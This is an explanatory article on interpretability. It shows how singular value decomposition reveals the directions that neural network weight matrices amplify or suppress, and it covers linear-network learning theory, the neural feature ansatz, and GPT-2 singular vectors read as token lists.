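# Singular value decomposition as a way to find the directions a neural network's weights amplify and suppress

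## What singular values and singular vectors say about a weight matrix

Singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks a matrix into pairs of input and output directions, each with a number for how much the matrix stretches or shrinks inputs along that direction. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs, apply it to a network's weights, the large matrices of numbers that hold what the network has learned. The SVD of a weight matrix ranks input directions by how much the matrix amplifies or suppresses them. The calculation needs only the weights, with no example texts or further training. Whether the directions correspond to anything a person would recognise depends on the matrix and has to be tested.

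### The parts of the network

A neural network represents its input as lists of numbers and transforms those lists layer by layer. An activation is the list at one point in the network for one input, such as a token (a word or piece of a word). Much of the computation is multiplication, Wx, where x is an activation and W is a weight matrix that stays fixed after training. Interpretability researchers commonly assume that a feature, meaning a property of the input that the model represents, corresponds to a direction in activation space. If so, we can look for the features a matrix passes on by finding the directions it amplifies.

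Today's language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described them in terms that much later work on weights has adopted. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. An attention head takes information from the streams of some tokens and adds it to the stream of another. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one token at a time. It multiplies the stream by an input matrix, puts each of the resulting numbers (the neurons) through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by an output matrix. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

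The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning. As Elhage and colleagues pointed out, if we ignore normalisation, we could rotate the stream, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and the model would behave identically. Inspecting a single coordinate is therefore not much use, and we need another way to choose directions. SVD is a natural candidate because the singular vectors rotate with the stream while the singular values stay the same.

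### The decomposition

The SVD of a matrix W is the product

W = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V are unit vectors v₁, v₂, … in the input space, all at right angles to one another. The columns of U are unit vectors u₁, u₂, … in the output space, also mutually orthogonal. Σ is zero except on its diagonal, which holds the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. Multiplying this out for an input x gives a sum:

Wx = σ₁(v₁ᵀx)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ᵀx)u₂ + … + σᵣ(vᵣᵀx)uᵣ

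Each term multiplies the component of x along v by σ and outputs the result along u. The right singular vector v is a read direction, the left singular vector u is the matching write direction, and σ is the gain between them. The number of nonzero terms, r, is the rank of the matrix, and the full list of singular values is its spectrum. Multiplying by the matrix removes any component of x along a read direction with zero gain, and shrinks a component with near-zero gain so much that it would be hard to recover in later layers.

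Every matrix has such a decomposition, and *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* gives a proof that also shows how to construct it. We choose v₁ to be the unit vector that W makes longest. W maps it to a vector of length σ₁ in the direction u₁. We then repeat the search among unit vectors orthogonal to v₁ to find v₂, and so on. The output directions are orthogonal too, because if u₁ and u₂ were not at right angles, tilting v₁ slightly towards or away from v₂ would make the output longer, which contradicts the choice of v₁. Geometrically, W turns the unit sphere of inputs into an ellipsoid whose axes lie along the write directions uᵢ and have half-lengths equal to the gains σᵢ.

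Take the matrix

W = [[-1.25, -1.75], [1.75, 1.25]]

W stretches inputs along one direction and shrinks them along another, though this is hard to see from its four entries. The input (1, 1)/√2, which has length one, comes out as (-3, 3)/√2, so W reads this direction with gain 3 and writes along (-1, 1)/√2. The input (1, -1)/√2, also of length one, comes out as (0.5, 0.5)/√2, so W reads this direction with gain 0.5 and writes along (1, 1)/√2. Any other input is a mixture of the two. For example, (1, 0) has a component of about 0.71 along each read direction, and the two terms contribute (-1.5, 1.5) and (0.25, 0.25). Their sum is (-1.25, 1.75), the first column of W.

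Eigenvectors don't generally show which directions a matrix amplifies or suppresses most. An eigenvector of W is an input that W sends to a multiple of itself, Wx = λx. The eigenvalues of this W are about ±1.22i. Because they are imaginary, W sends no nonzero real input to a real multiple of itself. They also don't show that W amplifies one direction six times as much as another. Eigenvectors are useful for checking whether a matrix's output resembles its input. Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues this way to find which attention heads copy tokens. They combined each head's weights with the embedding and unembedding matrices into one map from tokens to token scores, then looked for positive eigenvalues, which roughly mean that a group of tokens raises its own scores. By this measure, 10 of 12 heads in a one-layer model copied, though they warned that a matrix with only positive eigenvalues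 can still lower some tokens' own scores. SVD allows the input and output directions to differ, which suits a layer that takes in one feature and writes another. It also works for matrices that are not square, such as those of an MLP, which have no eigenvectors.

The sum of read-scale-write terms resembles an MLP, where each neuron also has an input direction and an output direction. *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* notes two differences. SVD is linear, while an MLP applies a nonlinear function between reading and writing. SVD's directions are also always orthogonal, while an MLP's usually can't all be, because it usually has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. SVD can't return more directions than the matrix has dimensions, which is a limitation if a model stores more features than that (superposition).

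Because the terms are in order of gain, keeping only the first k gives the closest rank-k matrix to W, as Eckart and Young proved in 1936. This holds whether the difference is measured by the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) or the spectral norm (its largest gain). For the spectral norm, the proof uses the fact that any matrix B of rank k sends so many inputs to zero that they must include a unit vector x built from v₁ to vₖ₊₁. For that x, (W − B)x is just Wx, whose length is at least σₖ₊₁. Every such B therefore has an error of at least σₖ₊₁, and keeping the first k terms gives exactly that error. In the example, the first term alone is [[-1.5, -1.5], [1.5, 1.5]], which differs from W by 0.25 in every entry and accounts for 97% of the sum of W's squared entries.

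### Gain and use

It is tempting to conclude that the first term does 97% of the work. It would, if activations extended equally in all directions, since the squared Frobenius norm is exactly the mean squared output for inputs of that kind. Real activations are far from that. To find what a matrix actually delivers, one needs M, the mean of xxᵀ over real inputs. (When activations average to zero, M is the activation covariance; otherwise it contains the average as well.) Because the write directions are orthogonal, the output along uᵢ is σᵢvᵢᵀx. Squaring this and averaging over inputs gives

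mean squared output along uᵢ = σᵢ² vᵢᵀMvᵢ

The first factor is a property of the weights. The second is the mean squared input along the read direction, which can't be determined from the weights alone.

Suppose the mean squared input is 0.01 along (1, 1)/√2 and 4 along (1, -1)/√2. The direction with gain 3 contributes 9 × 0.01 = 0.09 to the mean squared output, and the direction with gain 0.5 contributes 0.25 × 4 = 1.0. The "suppressed" direction therefore contributes eleven times as much as the "amplified" one. Keeping only the top singular direction, following Eckart and Young, would discard 92% of the mean squared output.

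Researchers who use SVD to shrink language models have had to deal with this problem because a bad approximation makes the model less accurate. *LatentLLM* (2025) contrasts the naive aim of minimising error in the weights with that of minimising error in the layer's outputs on sample text. The second aim requires taking the SVD of W multiplied by the square root of M, then undoing the multiplication. In the example, if inputs along the two read directions are uncorrelated, the adjusted singular values are 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 and 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, which reverses their ranking. *CARE* (2026) also aims to minimise error on real activations. Undoing the multiplication requires inverting a matrix that may be close to singular. *Dobi-SVD* (2025) argues that this often fails in practice, and instead decomposes the layer's outputs and reconstructs weights from them. *CARE* keeps the adjusted decomposition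 and blends in a multiple of the identity matrix so that the inverse exists. The papers differ on numerical method, but all three reject the plain SVD of the weights for compression because it minimises the wrong error.

The case is less one-sided for interpretability, because an average can hide rare, large inputs. A mean square of 0.01 could come from a direction that is zero except on one token in 10,000, where it reaches 10. On that token, a gain of 3 produces an output of 30, while the everyday direction typically produces about 1. Gain shows how large the output would be for such an input, which can be worth knowing even if the input is rare. Gain and activation size are also related in trained models. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) compared trained weights with the spectrum a random matrix would have, and found that in the language model Pythia the large-gain directions began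 to align with the activation covariance within 1,000 training updates.

In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) decomposed attention heads in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They noted that a head's output along a write direction depends on its attention scores as well as on how well the input lines up with the read direction. A high-gain direction therefore contributes nothing from a token that gets no attention. Even a large output may have no effect if later layers do not use it, so researchers remove the direction, a method called ablation, and see what changes in the model's behaviour.

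### Signs and near-ties

The decomposition does not fix the signs of the singular vectors. Flipping the signs of both u and v in a pair leaves the term σ(vᵀx)u unchanged, so software may return either version, but flipping only one would reverse the pair's contribution. The choice of sign matters when someone describes a direction in words, because the tokens most similar to a vector differ from those most similar to its negative. *Traveling Words* (2023), a study of attention heads, chooses the sign that brings the write direction closest to some token's embedding. That is reasonable for presentation, but vᵀx can be positive or negative when the network runs, and when it is negative the matrix writes along −u, so both ends of the axis may be meaningful.

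Nearly equal singular values cause a worse problem, because tiny changes in the weights can then rotate the singular vectors by a large angle. If two singular values are exactly equal, rotating the two read directions within their plane, and the write directions in the same way, gives an equally valid decomposition. If they are only close, the vectors are well defined but unstable. For example, the matrix [[1.01, 0], [0, 1.00]] has the coordinate axes as its singular vectors. Changing both off-diagonal entries to 0.01 turns the vectors by about 32 degrees, while the singular values move only to about 1.016 and 0.994. The same change to a diagonal matrix with singular values of 3 and 0.5 would turn the vectors by about a quarter of a degree.

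In an even starker example from *Singular vectors under random perturbation* (Vu, 2010), the matrices [[1+ε, 0], [0, 1−ε]] and [[1, ε], [ε, 1]] have the same singular values, but their singular vectors differ by 45 degrees however small ε is. In general, by a classical theorem of Wedin, the sine of the angle between the old and new top singular vectors is at most a constant times the size of the change divided by the gap between the first two singular values. This is a worst-case bound, and Vu showed that random noise affects the singular vectors of a low-rank matrix less. With noise entries of ±1 in an n × n matrix of rank r, a gap of order √(r log n) is enough, whereas Wedin's bound requires one of order √n, provided the top singular value is large enough. For an attention head of rank 64 in a 768-dimensional stream, these are roughly 21 and 28, so, with the constants unknown, I would not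 expect Vu's result to help much there.

When several singular values are nearly equal, the subspace spanned by their singular vectors is stable as long as a clear gap separates those values from the rest. The individual vectors are less stable, so it is safer to interpret the group as a whole. Even a striking interpretation of a single vector in the group is doubtful, since a slightly different training run could have produced a different mixture.

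### Different weights, same network

Two networks can compute exactly the same function even though their weight matrices have different singular values.

The simplest case involves ReLU, a nonlinear function that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. One can therefore multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by that number without changing the network's function. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) describes this symmetry formally. Consider two neurons with input matrix [[1, 0], [0, 2]] and an output matrix equal to the identity. The top read direction is the second coordinate. If we multiply the first neuron's input weights by 10 and divide its output weights by 10, the input matrix becomes [[10, 0], [0, 2]] and the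 top read direction becomes the first coordinate. The network still returns ReLU(x₁) and 2·ReLU(x₂). *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks* (2026) points out that training itself can drift along these rescaling directions, leaving adjacent layers badly out of balance without affecting the function.

Whether scale can be moved from one matrix to another without changing the network's output depends on the architecture. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) reports that in transformers this works for a head's query and key matrices, for its value and output matrices, and for ReLU MLPs. It fails for MLPs with GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU that GPT-2 uses, because doubling the input of GELU does not double its output. In SwiGLU, the gated MLP of many newer models, it works for the part that does not pass through the gate. Where the output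 stays the same, the split of scale between the two matrices is no guide to what the model computes, but it does affect later training. When Kim rescaled matrix pairs in a saved 123.8-million-parameter model, its loss barely changed, but training resumed from that point ended with a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) 3.78 higher.

Kim's rescalings multiply a whole matrix by one number, which changes every gain by the same factor and preserves their ranking. Attention heads allow much more general changes. A head first multiplies the stream by its value matrix W_V, which compresses it to a short vector of perhaps 64 numbers, and then multiplies by its output matrix W_O to get back to full size. For any invertible matrix A, replacing W_V by AW_V and W_O by W_OA⁻¹ leaves the product W_OW_V unchanged, so the head computes the same function. If W_V = U₁Σ₁V₁ᵀ has full rank,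 choosing A = Σ₁⁻¹U₁ᵀ turns the value matrix into V₁ᵀ, whose singular values all equal 1. The gains of a value matrix on its own therefore depend on how training happened to split the product between W_V and W_O. W_V by itself determines only which subspace the head reads. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) derives the full conditions under which two sets of attention weights define the same function.

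Researchers get round the problem by decomposing products. Elhage and colleagues showed that a head uses its four matrices only in two combinations. The output-value matrix W_OW_V determines what the head moves: attending to a token with stream x adds W_OW_Vx, weighted by the attention, to the current token's stream. The query-key matrix W_QᵀW_K determines where the head attends, through the score x_qᵀW_QᵀW_Kx_k, where x_q is the stream of the token doing the attending and x_k that of a token it might attend to. In terms of singular vectors this score is

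σ₁(u₁ᵀx_q)(v₁ᵀx_k) + σ₂(u₂ᵀx_q)(v₂ᵀx_k) + …

so the head attends strongly when one token extends along v and the other along the matching u. Nothing gets written here; the left singular vector is a second pattern to match. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) accordingly defines a head's singular vectors as those of W_QᵀW_K. Both products are large and of low rank. In most of the models Elhage and colleagues studied, they are 768 × 768 with at most 64 nonzero singular values, which means each product has at least 704 orthogonal input directions with a gain of exactly zero.

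| Matrix | Right singular vector (read direction) | Left singular vector (write direction) |
|---|---|---|
| Output-value, W_OW_V | direction in the attended token's stream | direction added to the current token's stream |
| Query-key, W_QᵀW_K | direction in the attended token's stream | matching direction in the current token's stream |
| MLP input | direction in the stream | pattern across neurons, before the nonlinear function |
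| MLP output | pattern across neurons, after the nonlinear function | direction added to the stream |
| Unembedding | direction in the final stream | pattern across token scores |

Many papers treat activations as rows and write xW where this table assumes Wx. This transposes the matrix, which swaps its left and right singular vectors. For instance, Gentile and colleagues work with W_VW_O and describe the left singular vectors as the directions a head reads from.

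This remedy does not work in every case. Many recent models use rotary position embedding, which rotates queries and keys according to their position in the text. This puts a rotation between W_Qᵀ and W_K that depends on the distance between the two tokens, so the plain product gives the score only at distance zero. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that rotary embedding rules out many of the joint changes to queries and keys that would otherwise preserve the function, though rescaling by a single number remains possible. The output-value product is unaffected. In an MLP, the nonlinear function comes between the two matrices, so they cannot be combined into a single product. Researchers decompose them separately, and for a ReLU network the resulting spectra depend on how the neurons happen to be scaled.

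### Absorbing the normalisation weights

One more set of weights usually sits in front of W. Before a head or MLP reads the residual stream, the model normalises it. In the common version, layer normalisation, it subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. Call the vector after the first two steps x̂, the learned weights g and the biases b. The next matrix then computes

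W(diag(g)x̂ + b) = (W diag(g))x̂ + Wb

where diag(g) is the matrix with g on its diagonal. The input x̂ meets g and W only as the product W diag(g), and the rest, Wb, is a constant. A model could therefore double an entry of g and the matching entry of b, halve the matching column of W (and of any other matrix that reads the same normalised vector), and behave exactly as before. The raw W can mislead badly. If W = [[2, 0], [0, 1]] and g = (0.1, 1), then W on its own seems to favour the first coordinate by two to one, while the product favours the second by five to one. Researchers therefore absorb g into W and decompose the result.

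Subtracting the mean is also a linear step. It removes the component along the vector whose entries are all equal, so no head or MLP receives that component. Gentile and colleagues also remove this direction from the matrices that read the stream and those that write to it, because otherwise a singular vector might point partly along a direction that the model discards. RMSNorm, a variant in many newer models, does not subtract the mean, so this step does not apply to models that use it.

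Division by the standard deviation is the only part of normalisation that a weight matrix cannot absorb, because the divisor differs from token to token. It scales the whole vector by one number, so it does not change the read directions or the ratios between gains within a matrix. Elhage and colleagues treat it as a varying factor on everything that passes through a given normalisation step, and note that this makes paths through different sets of layers harder to compare. For example, a gain of 3 in layer 2 and a gain of 3 in layer 20 act on inputs that the model has divided by different amounts.

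## A linear network learning a table of facts: how data shapes singular directions

Even a matrix of random numbers has singular vectors, so a trained network's singular vectors need not mean anything. Any meaning they have comes from training, which builds the weights out of correlations in the data. Nobody can follow this process exactly for most networks, but it can be done for a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by two or more matrices with no nonlinear function between them. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) derives exactly how the weights change during training in a deep linear network that learns the properties of two animals and two plants.

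### The table and its singular vectors

The network has four inputs, one per item, and seven outputs, one per property. To present the canary, one sets the canary input to 1 and the others to 0. A first matrix W₁ turns the input into 16 hidden numbers, and a second matrix W₂ turns those into predictions. Training adjusts both matrices to reduce the squared difference from this table:

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
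|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The table is a 7 × 4 matrix, so it has an SVD. Its read directions are patterns over items, and its write directions are patterns over properties. A read direction, its matching write direction and their gain together form a mode.

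| Gain | Read direction (canary, salmon, oak, rose) | Write direction | Distinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| √7 ≈ 2.65 | (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 | all properties positive, growing the most | none: what the items share |
| √3 ≈ 1.73 | (1, 1, -1, -1)/2 | moving, flying, swimming against roots, bark, petals | animals from plants |
| 1 | (1, -1, 0, 0)/√2 | flying against swimming | canary from salmon |
| 1 | (0, 0, 1, -1)/√2 | bark against petals | oak from rose |

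A distinction has a large gain when many properties vary with it across many items. Six of the seven properties differ between animals and plants, but only two differ between the canary and the salmon.

The last two gains are equal, so their singular vectors are not unique. "Canary and oak against salmon and rose" is as valid a read direction as "canary against salmon", although it doesn't match a natural category. Giving the canary feathers and the salmon scales would raise the gain of the canary–salmon mode to √2 and break the tie.

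Other data can produce singular vectors that are harder to name even without ties. Saxe and colleagues show that if the items form a ring, each sharing properties with its neighbours, the read directions are waves of increasing frequency around the ring.

### Strong modes first

Let C be the sum of yxᵀ over the four examples, where y is the column of correct properties for input x. This is just the table. Let M be the corresponding sum of xxᵀ, which here is the identity. (The previous section used the mean instead of the sum, but that only changes the scale.) With a small learning rate, gradient descent follows

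τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(C − W₂W₁M)

τ dW₂/dt = (C − W₂W₁M)W₁ᵀ

where t counts passes through the data and τ is the inverse of the learning rate. The bracket is the part of the table that the network has yet to learn. Each matrix changes in proportion to this error multiplied by the other matrix, so if both start near zero, both grow slowly at first.

If M is the identity and the initial weights are small, the modes of C grow almost independently. The network's overall map is then

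W₂W₁ = a₁u₁v₁ᵀ + a₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The vectors u and v are the singular vectors of the table, and only the strengths a change. Each strength obeys τ da/dt = 2a(s − a), where s is the gain of that mode in the table. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

Early on, a grows like a₀e^(2st/τ), so a mode with a larger s has a higher growth rate. Growth slows as a approaches s. Starting from a small value ε, a mode comes within ε of its final strength in about (τ/s) ln(s/ε), which is roughly proportional to 1/s.

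With a₀ = 0.0001, the value Saxe and colleagues used, the shared mode of the table above reaches half its final strength at 1.9τ, the animal–plant mode at 2.8τ, and the last two at 4.6τ. In a network with a single matrix, each strength instead grows as s(1 − e^(−t/τ)), apart from a small starting term, so every mode reaches half its final strength at about 0.7τ.

The delay between modes causes temporary mistakes. The network's prediction that a salmon flies is the sum of three contributions, which end up at 0.25 from the shared mode, 0.25 from the animal–plant mode and −0.5 from the canary–salmon mode. These add up to 0, the correct answer, but the network learns the negative contribution last, so the prediction first climbs to about 0.43. Keeping only the top two modes of the finished network would bring the mistake back, with a prediction of 0.5.

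The solution also describes the individual matrices. If A is the diagonal matrix of strengths, then

W₁ = R√A Vᵀ and W₂ = U√A Rᵀ

where R is an arbitrary rotation of the hidden numbers. The read directions of W₁ are therefore the table's patterns over items, and the write directions of W₂ are its patterns over properties, each with gain √a. The hidden side has no preferred axes. Other ways of splitting the same product between W₁ and W₂, like those available to a head's value and output matrices, would generally spoil the match, but training from small weights mostly avoids them. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, showed that the difference between a mode's squared strengths in the two matrices stays constant during training. If it starts near zero, the two matrices end up sharing the gain equally.

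### How far the result extends

The exact solution assumes a linear network, small initial weights, a small learning rate, and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. In their 2013 paper, Saxe and colleagues also tested a nonlinear network that used tanh, on 32 items whose 1,000 properties followed a branching tree. Its learning curves stayed close to the linear formula, though the researchers warned that this probably depends on the problem.

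The order of learning also depends on the training algorithm. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) found that a six-layer linear network learned the modes in the same order under stochastic gradient descent, which uses random samples of the data, but took longer. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analysed spectral gradient descent, an idealised relative of the optimiser Muon. It increases all the modes at the same rate, so the weakest finish first. A large gain therefore doesn't prove that a network learned something early.

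Some patterns are too weak to appear among the singular vectors at all. Suppose a category covers k of N items and f of F properties, and that a property is present with probability p inside the category and q elsewhere. Saxe and colleagues define its coherence as

(p − q)²/(q(1 − q)) × kf/√(NF)

In their large random tables, the network recovers the category only if this number exceeds 1. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and a first factor of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 properties has a coherence of 1.26, which is enough. A category of 30 items and 30 properties has a coherence of 0.71, which is too low for the network to distinguish it from noise.

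### Correlated and unequal inputs

Without the assumption about the inputs, even the final singular vectors change. Learning stops when the error term is zero, that is, when W₂W₁M = C. If M is invertible, the best linear map is

W = CM⁻¹

This has the same singular vectors as C when M is a multiple of the identity, but in general it does not.

In the mildest departure, M has the same axes as the read directions of C but different variances along them. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025) analyses this case, in which the modes still separate. If the inputs have strength m along a read direction, the growth equation becomes τ da/dt = 2a(s − ma). The early growth rate still depends only on s, but the final gain is s/m. A mode with s = 2 and m = 4 ends with a gain of 0.5, while one with s = 1 and m = 0.1 ends with a gain of 10. The network learns the second mode more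 slowly, even though its final gain is 20 times as large.

Correlations between inputs also turn the directions. Suppose

C = [[2, 0], [0, 1]] and M = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

The top read direction of C is the first input. The best map, however, is approximately

W = [[5.56, -4.44], [-2.22, 2.78]]

Its top read direction is about (0.75, -0.66), 41 degrees away, with a gain of 7.9. This direction is close to the difference between the two inputs, which varies least because they usually rise and fall together. The inverse of M amplifies such low-variance directions, so the top singular vector of a weight matrix can reflect a correction for correlated inputs as well as a strong association in the data.

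Unequal frequency alone does not have this effect in the animal example. Showing the canary ten times as often multiplies both its column of C and its entry of M by ten, and these factors cancel in CM⁻¹. The best map is still the original table, though the order of learning may change. For general inputs, there is no comparable formula for the whole course of training. *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (2026) assumes that M has a single "spike" of extra variance, which reduces training to two variables.

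### From linear networks to average gradients

A nonlinear network has no single table whose SVD training could copy. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed a replacement, and published the work in *Science* in 2024. For a matrix W that receives activations h, let ∇f be the gradient of the network's output with respect to h. It gives the change in output for a small change in each coordinate of h. Averaging over n training examples gives

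G = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(hᵢ)∇f(hᵢ)ᵀ

For a unit vector z, the number zᵀGz is the mean squared sensitivity of the output to a small movement along z. The proposal, known as the neural feature ansatz, is that

WᵀW ∝ Gᵖ

for some positive power p. Since WᵀW = VΣ²Vᵀ, its eigenvectors are the read directions of W and its eigenvalues are the squared gains. If the ansatz holds, the top read directions are those to which the output is most sensitive.

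The 2022 version used p = 1. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 classification tasks with tabular data, and the median correlation between the entries of the two matrices was above 0.85. They subtracted the initial weights before computing WᵀW, so this result applies to what training added, not to the whole matrix. On four tasks with photographs of faces, the first-layer correlations ranged from 0.970 to 0.998, and in the deeper layers of one face network they stayed above 0.78. According to its abstract, the published version, *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks*, extends the evidence to convolutional and recurrent networks and to transformer language models.

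They also tested a network that identified lipstick in photographs with 90.79% accuracy. The diagonal of WᵀW in its first layer was largest for pixels around the eyes. (Each pixel's diagonal entry is the sum, over all read directions, of its squared weight times the squared gain.) Replacing the lips in all test images with one person's lips reduced accuracy by 3.66%, while replacing the eyes reduced it by 27.22%. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because inspecting the weights led to a correct and surprising prediction about what the network used.

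Part of the agreement between WᵀW and G is automatic. The output depends on h only through Wh, so by the chain rule

G = WᵀQW

where Q is the average outer product of gradients taken just after the matrix. Nyström (2026), in *A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, builds an analysis on this identity. If W gives a direction zero gain, the output cannot be sensitive to it, trained or not. If Q happened to be a multiple of the identity, the ansatz would hold with p = 1 for any weights at all. High similarity can therefore be less impressive than it looks. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, report a five-layer linear network in which the cosine similarity between WᵀW and G^(1/5) was already 0.915 before training. It reached 1.000 afterwards.

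### Proofs and counterexamples

The link is exact in Saxe and colleagues' linear network. There the gradients are the same for every input, and the formulas above give W₁ᵀW₁ = VAVᵀ and G = VA²Vᵀ, so W₁ᵀW₁ = G^(1/2). Tansley and colleagues proved that with L layers the power is 1/L, as long as adjacent layers start out balanced, meaning that WₗWₗᵀ = Wₗ₊₁ᵀWₗ₊₁. If they start out unbalanced, weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, removes the imbalance exponentially fast, and the same relation holds in the limit. For nonlinear networks, *Feature Learning as Alignment* (Beaglehole et al., 2024) proves a related alignment early in training, in specific high-dimensional settings.

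Tansley and colleagues also found a very small counterexample. A network that computes ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) can use the identity as its first matrix, so all input directions have the same gain. But if inputs fall equally often in each quadrant,

G = ¼[[2, 1], [1, 2]]

which means that the mean squared sensitivity is three times as high when both inputs move together as when they move in opposite directions. No power of G is proportional to the identity. Adding a third neuron that reads x₁ + x₂ and has an output weight of zero makes the ansatz hold perfectly with p = 1, although that neuron does nothing. A good fit is thus no guarantee that the network uses everything its first matrix reads.

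Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derived a replacement that has to hold once training with weight decay has fully converged. At that point the gradient of the loss exactly balances the pull of weight decay. Multiplying this balance by Wᵀ gives

WᵀW = −(1/nλ) Σᵢ (∇ℓᵢ)hᵢᵀ

where λ is the strength of weight decay and ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i with respect to hᵢ. This formula includes the activations themselves, which G leaves out, and needs no adjustable power. A matching formula for WWᵀ covers the write directions.

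They then built a case in which the two formulas disagree. The target was 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and all but about one in 100,000 examples were the single input (1, 1, 0, 0). At that input, changing x₃ or x₄ slightly has no effect, so G consists almost entirely of x₁ and x₂. The network still had to fit the rare examples, where x₃x₄ matters far more, and WᵀW was concentrated on x₃ and x₄. The cosine similarity between WᵀW and G was below 0.068, against 0.994 for the new formula. The ansatz failed here, but the result is encouraging for reading weights, because the large gains revealed a rare computation that average gradients missed. In their image networks, the new formula correlated poorly with WᵀW for most of training and rose sharply only near the end, so it may be a poor guide to a model whose training stopped earlier.

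Nyström requires only that WᵀW and G share eigenvectors, whatever their eigenvalues, which is a weaker condition than a power law. The two-neuron counterexample satisfies this condition, because every vector is an eigenvector of the identity. But the condition fails if we double the first neuron's input weights and halve its output weight, which makes x₁ the top read direction and leaves G unchanged. In experiments on small fully connected networks, Nyström found that alignment depended on the layer and on the scale of the weights, and that lower prediction error did not always bring better alignment.

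The identity G = WᵀQW also shows where this evidence is weakest. For two read directions vᵢ and vⱼ, it gives

vᵢᵀGvⱼ = σᵢσⱼ uᵢᵀQuⱼ

If WᵀW and G share these eigenvectors, this number is zero for every pair with different gains. But it is also close to zero when both gains are small, no matter how much Q mixes the two write directions. So a high overall correlation can support an interpretation of the top read directions and still provide almost no evidence about the bottom ones.

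## GPT-2 and CLIP: reading singular vectors as words

The coordinates of a language model's residual stream don't have names like "canary" or "flies", as the inputs and outputs of the network that learned about animals and plants did, so a singular vector there is just a long list of numbers. In 2022 Beren Millidge and Sid Black, of the AI safety company Conjecture, found a way to turn such vectors into words. They worked on GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019, and reported that most of the leading singular vectors in the later layers had a recognisable theme. Much of the later work on the singular vectors of language models builds on or challenges their study.

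### From a vector to a list of tokens

GPT-2's unembedding matrix has one row for each of the model's roughly 50,000 tokens and scores them from the final residual stream. Researchers had already applied it to the residual stream at earlier layers to see which tokens the model would favour if it stopped there. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, applied it to the model's weights. Multiplying the unembedding matrix by any weight vector with the same dimension as the residual stream gives a score for each token, and the highest-scoring tokens serve as a description of the vector.

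Millidge and Black did this with singular vectors:

1. Take the output-value matrix of an attention head, or the input or output matrix of an MLP.
2. Compute its SVD.
3. Keep the singular vectors that lie in the residual stream. These are the read directions of an MLP's input matrix and the write directions of its output matrix. An output-value matrix has both kinds, and Millidge and Black used the write directions.
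4. Multiply each vector by the unembedding matrix.
5. List the highest-scoring tokens, and do the same for the negative of the vector.

Suppose the stream had two dimensions, with "fire" at (0.9, 0.2), "ice" at (-0.8, 0.3) and "the" at (0.1, 0.9). The write direction (1, 0) would give them scores of 0.9, -0.8 and 0.1. "Fire" would rank first for this vector, and "ice" would rank first for its negative.

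For a write direction, the score is the amount by which one unit of output along that direction would raise the token's final score, if we ignore the last normalisation and anything later layers do. The score is a less direct guide to a read direction. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the start, so the score measures how far a token's initial vector extends along the read direction, but by layer 20 the stream may look quite different from that initial vector.

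Dar and colleagues checked whether such lists are related to what the model computes. They ran GPT-2 medium on 60 film reviews and found the most active weight vectors in each layer. The top 100 tokens of those vectors overlapped more with the top 100 tokens of that layer's actual output than with those of a randomly chosen output. This supports the translation in general, though they tested the weights of neurons and attention heads without an SVD. They also warned that a vocabulary may not capture everything a weight does.

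### Themes in GPT-2

Most of Millidge and Black's examples come from GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers with 16 heads each. Here are the themes they found in five heads of layer 22:

| Head | Themes of its leading singular vectors |
|---|---|
| 10 | writing; recordings; newspapers and reading; social media |
| 15 | playing; musicians, theatre and film-makers; organisations and teams |
| 8 | countries, cities and other places, plus one vector for computer operating systems |
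| 3 | frost; rain; killing and the undead; dogs and other animals |
| 2 | punctuation; many vectors with no clear theme |

Often a head had one broad subject and each vector covered part of it, but head 3 was an exception. It also had a vector with words for fire at one end and words for ice at the other. Millidge and Black suggested that opposites can share an axis with little loss because both are rarely needed at once. In most cases, though, the two ends were different aspects of the same subject, such as "hearing" and "listening".

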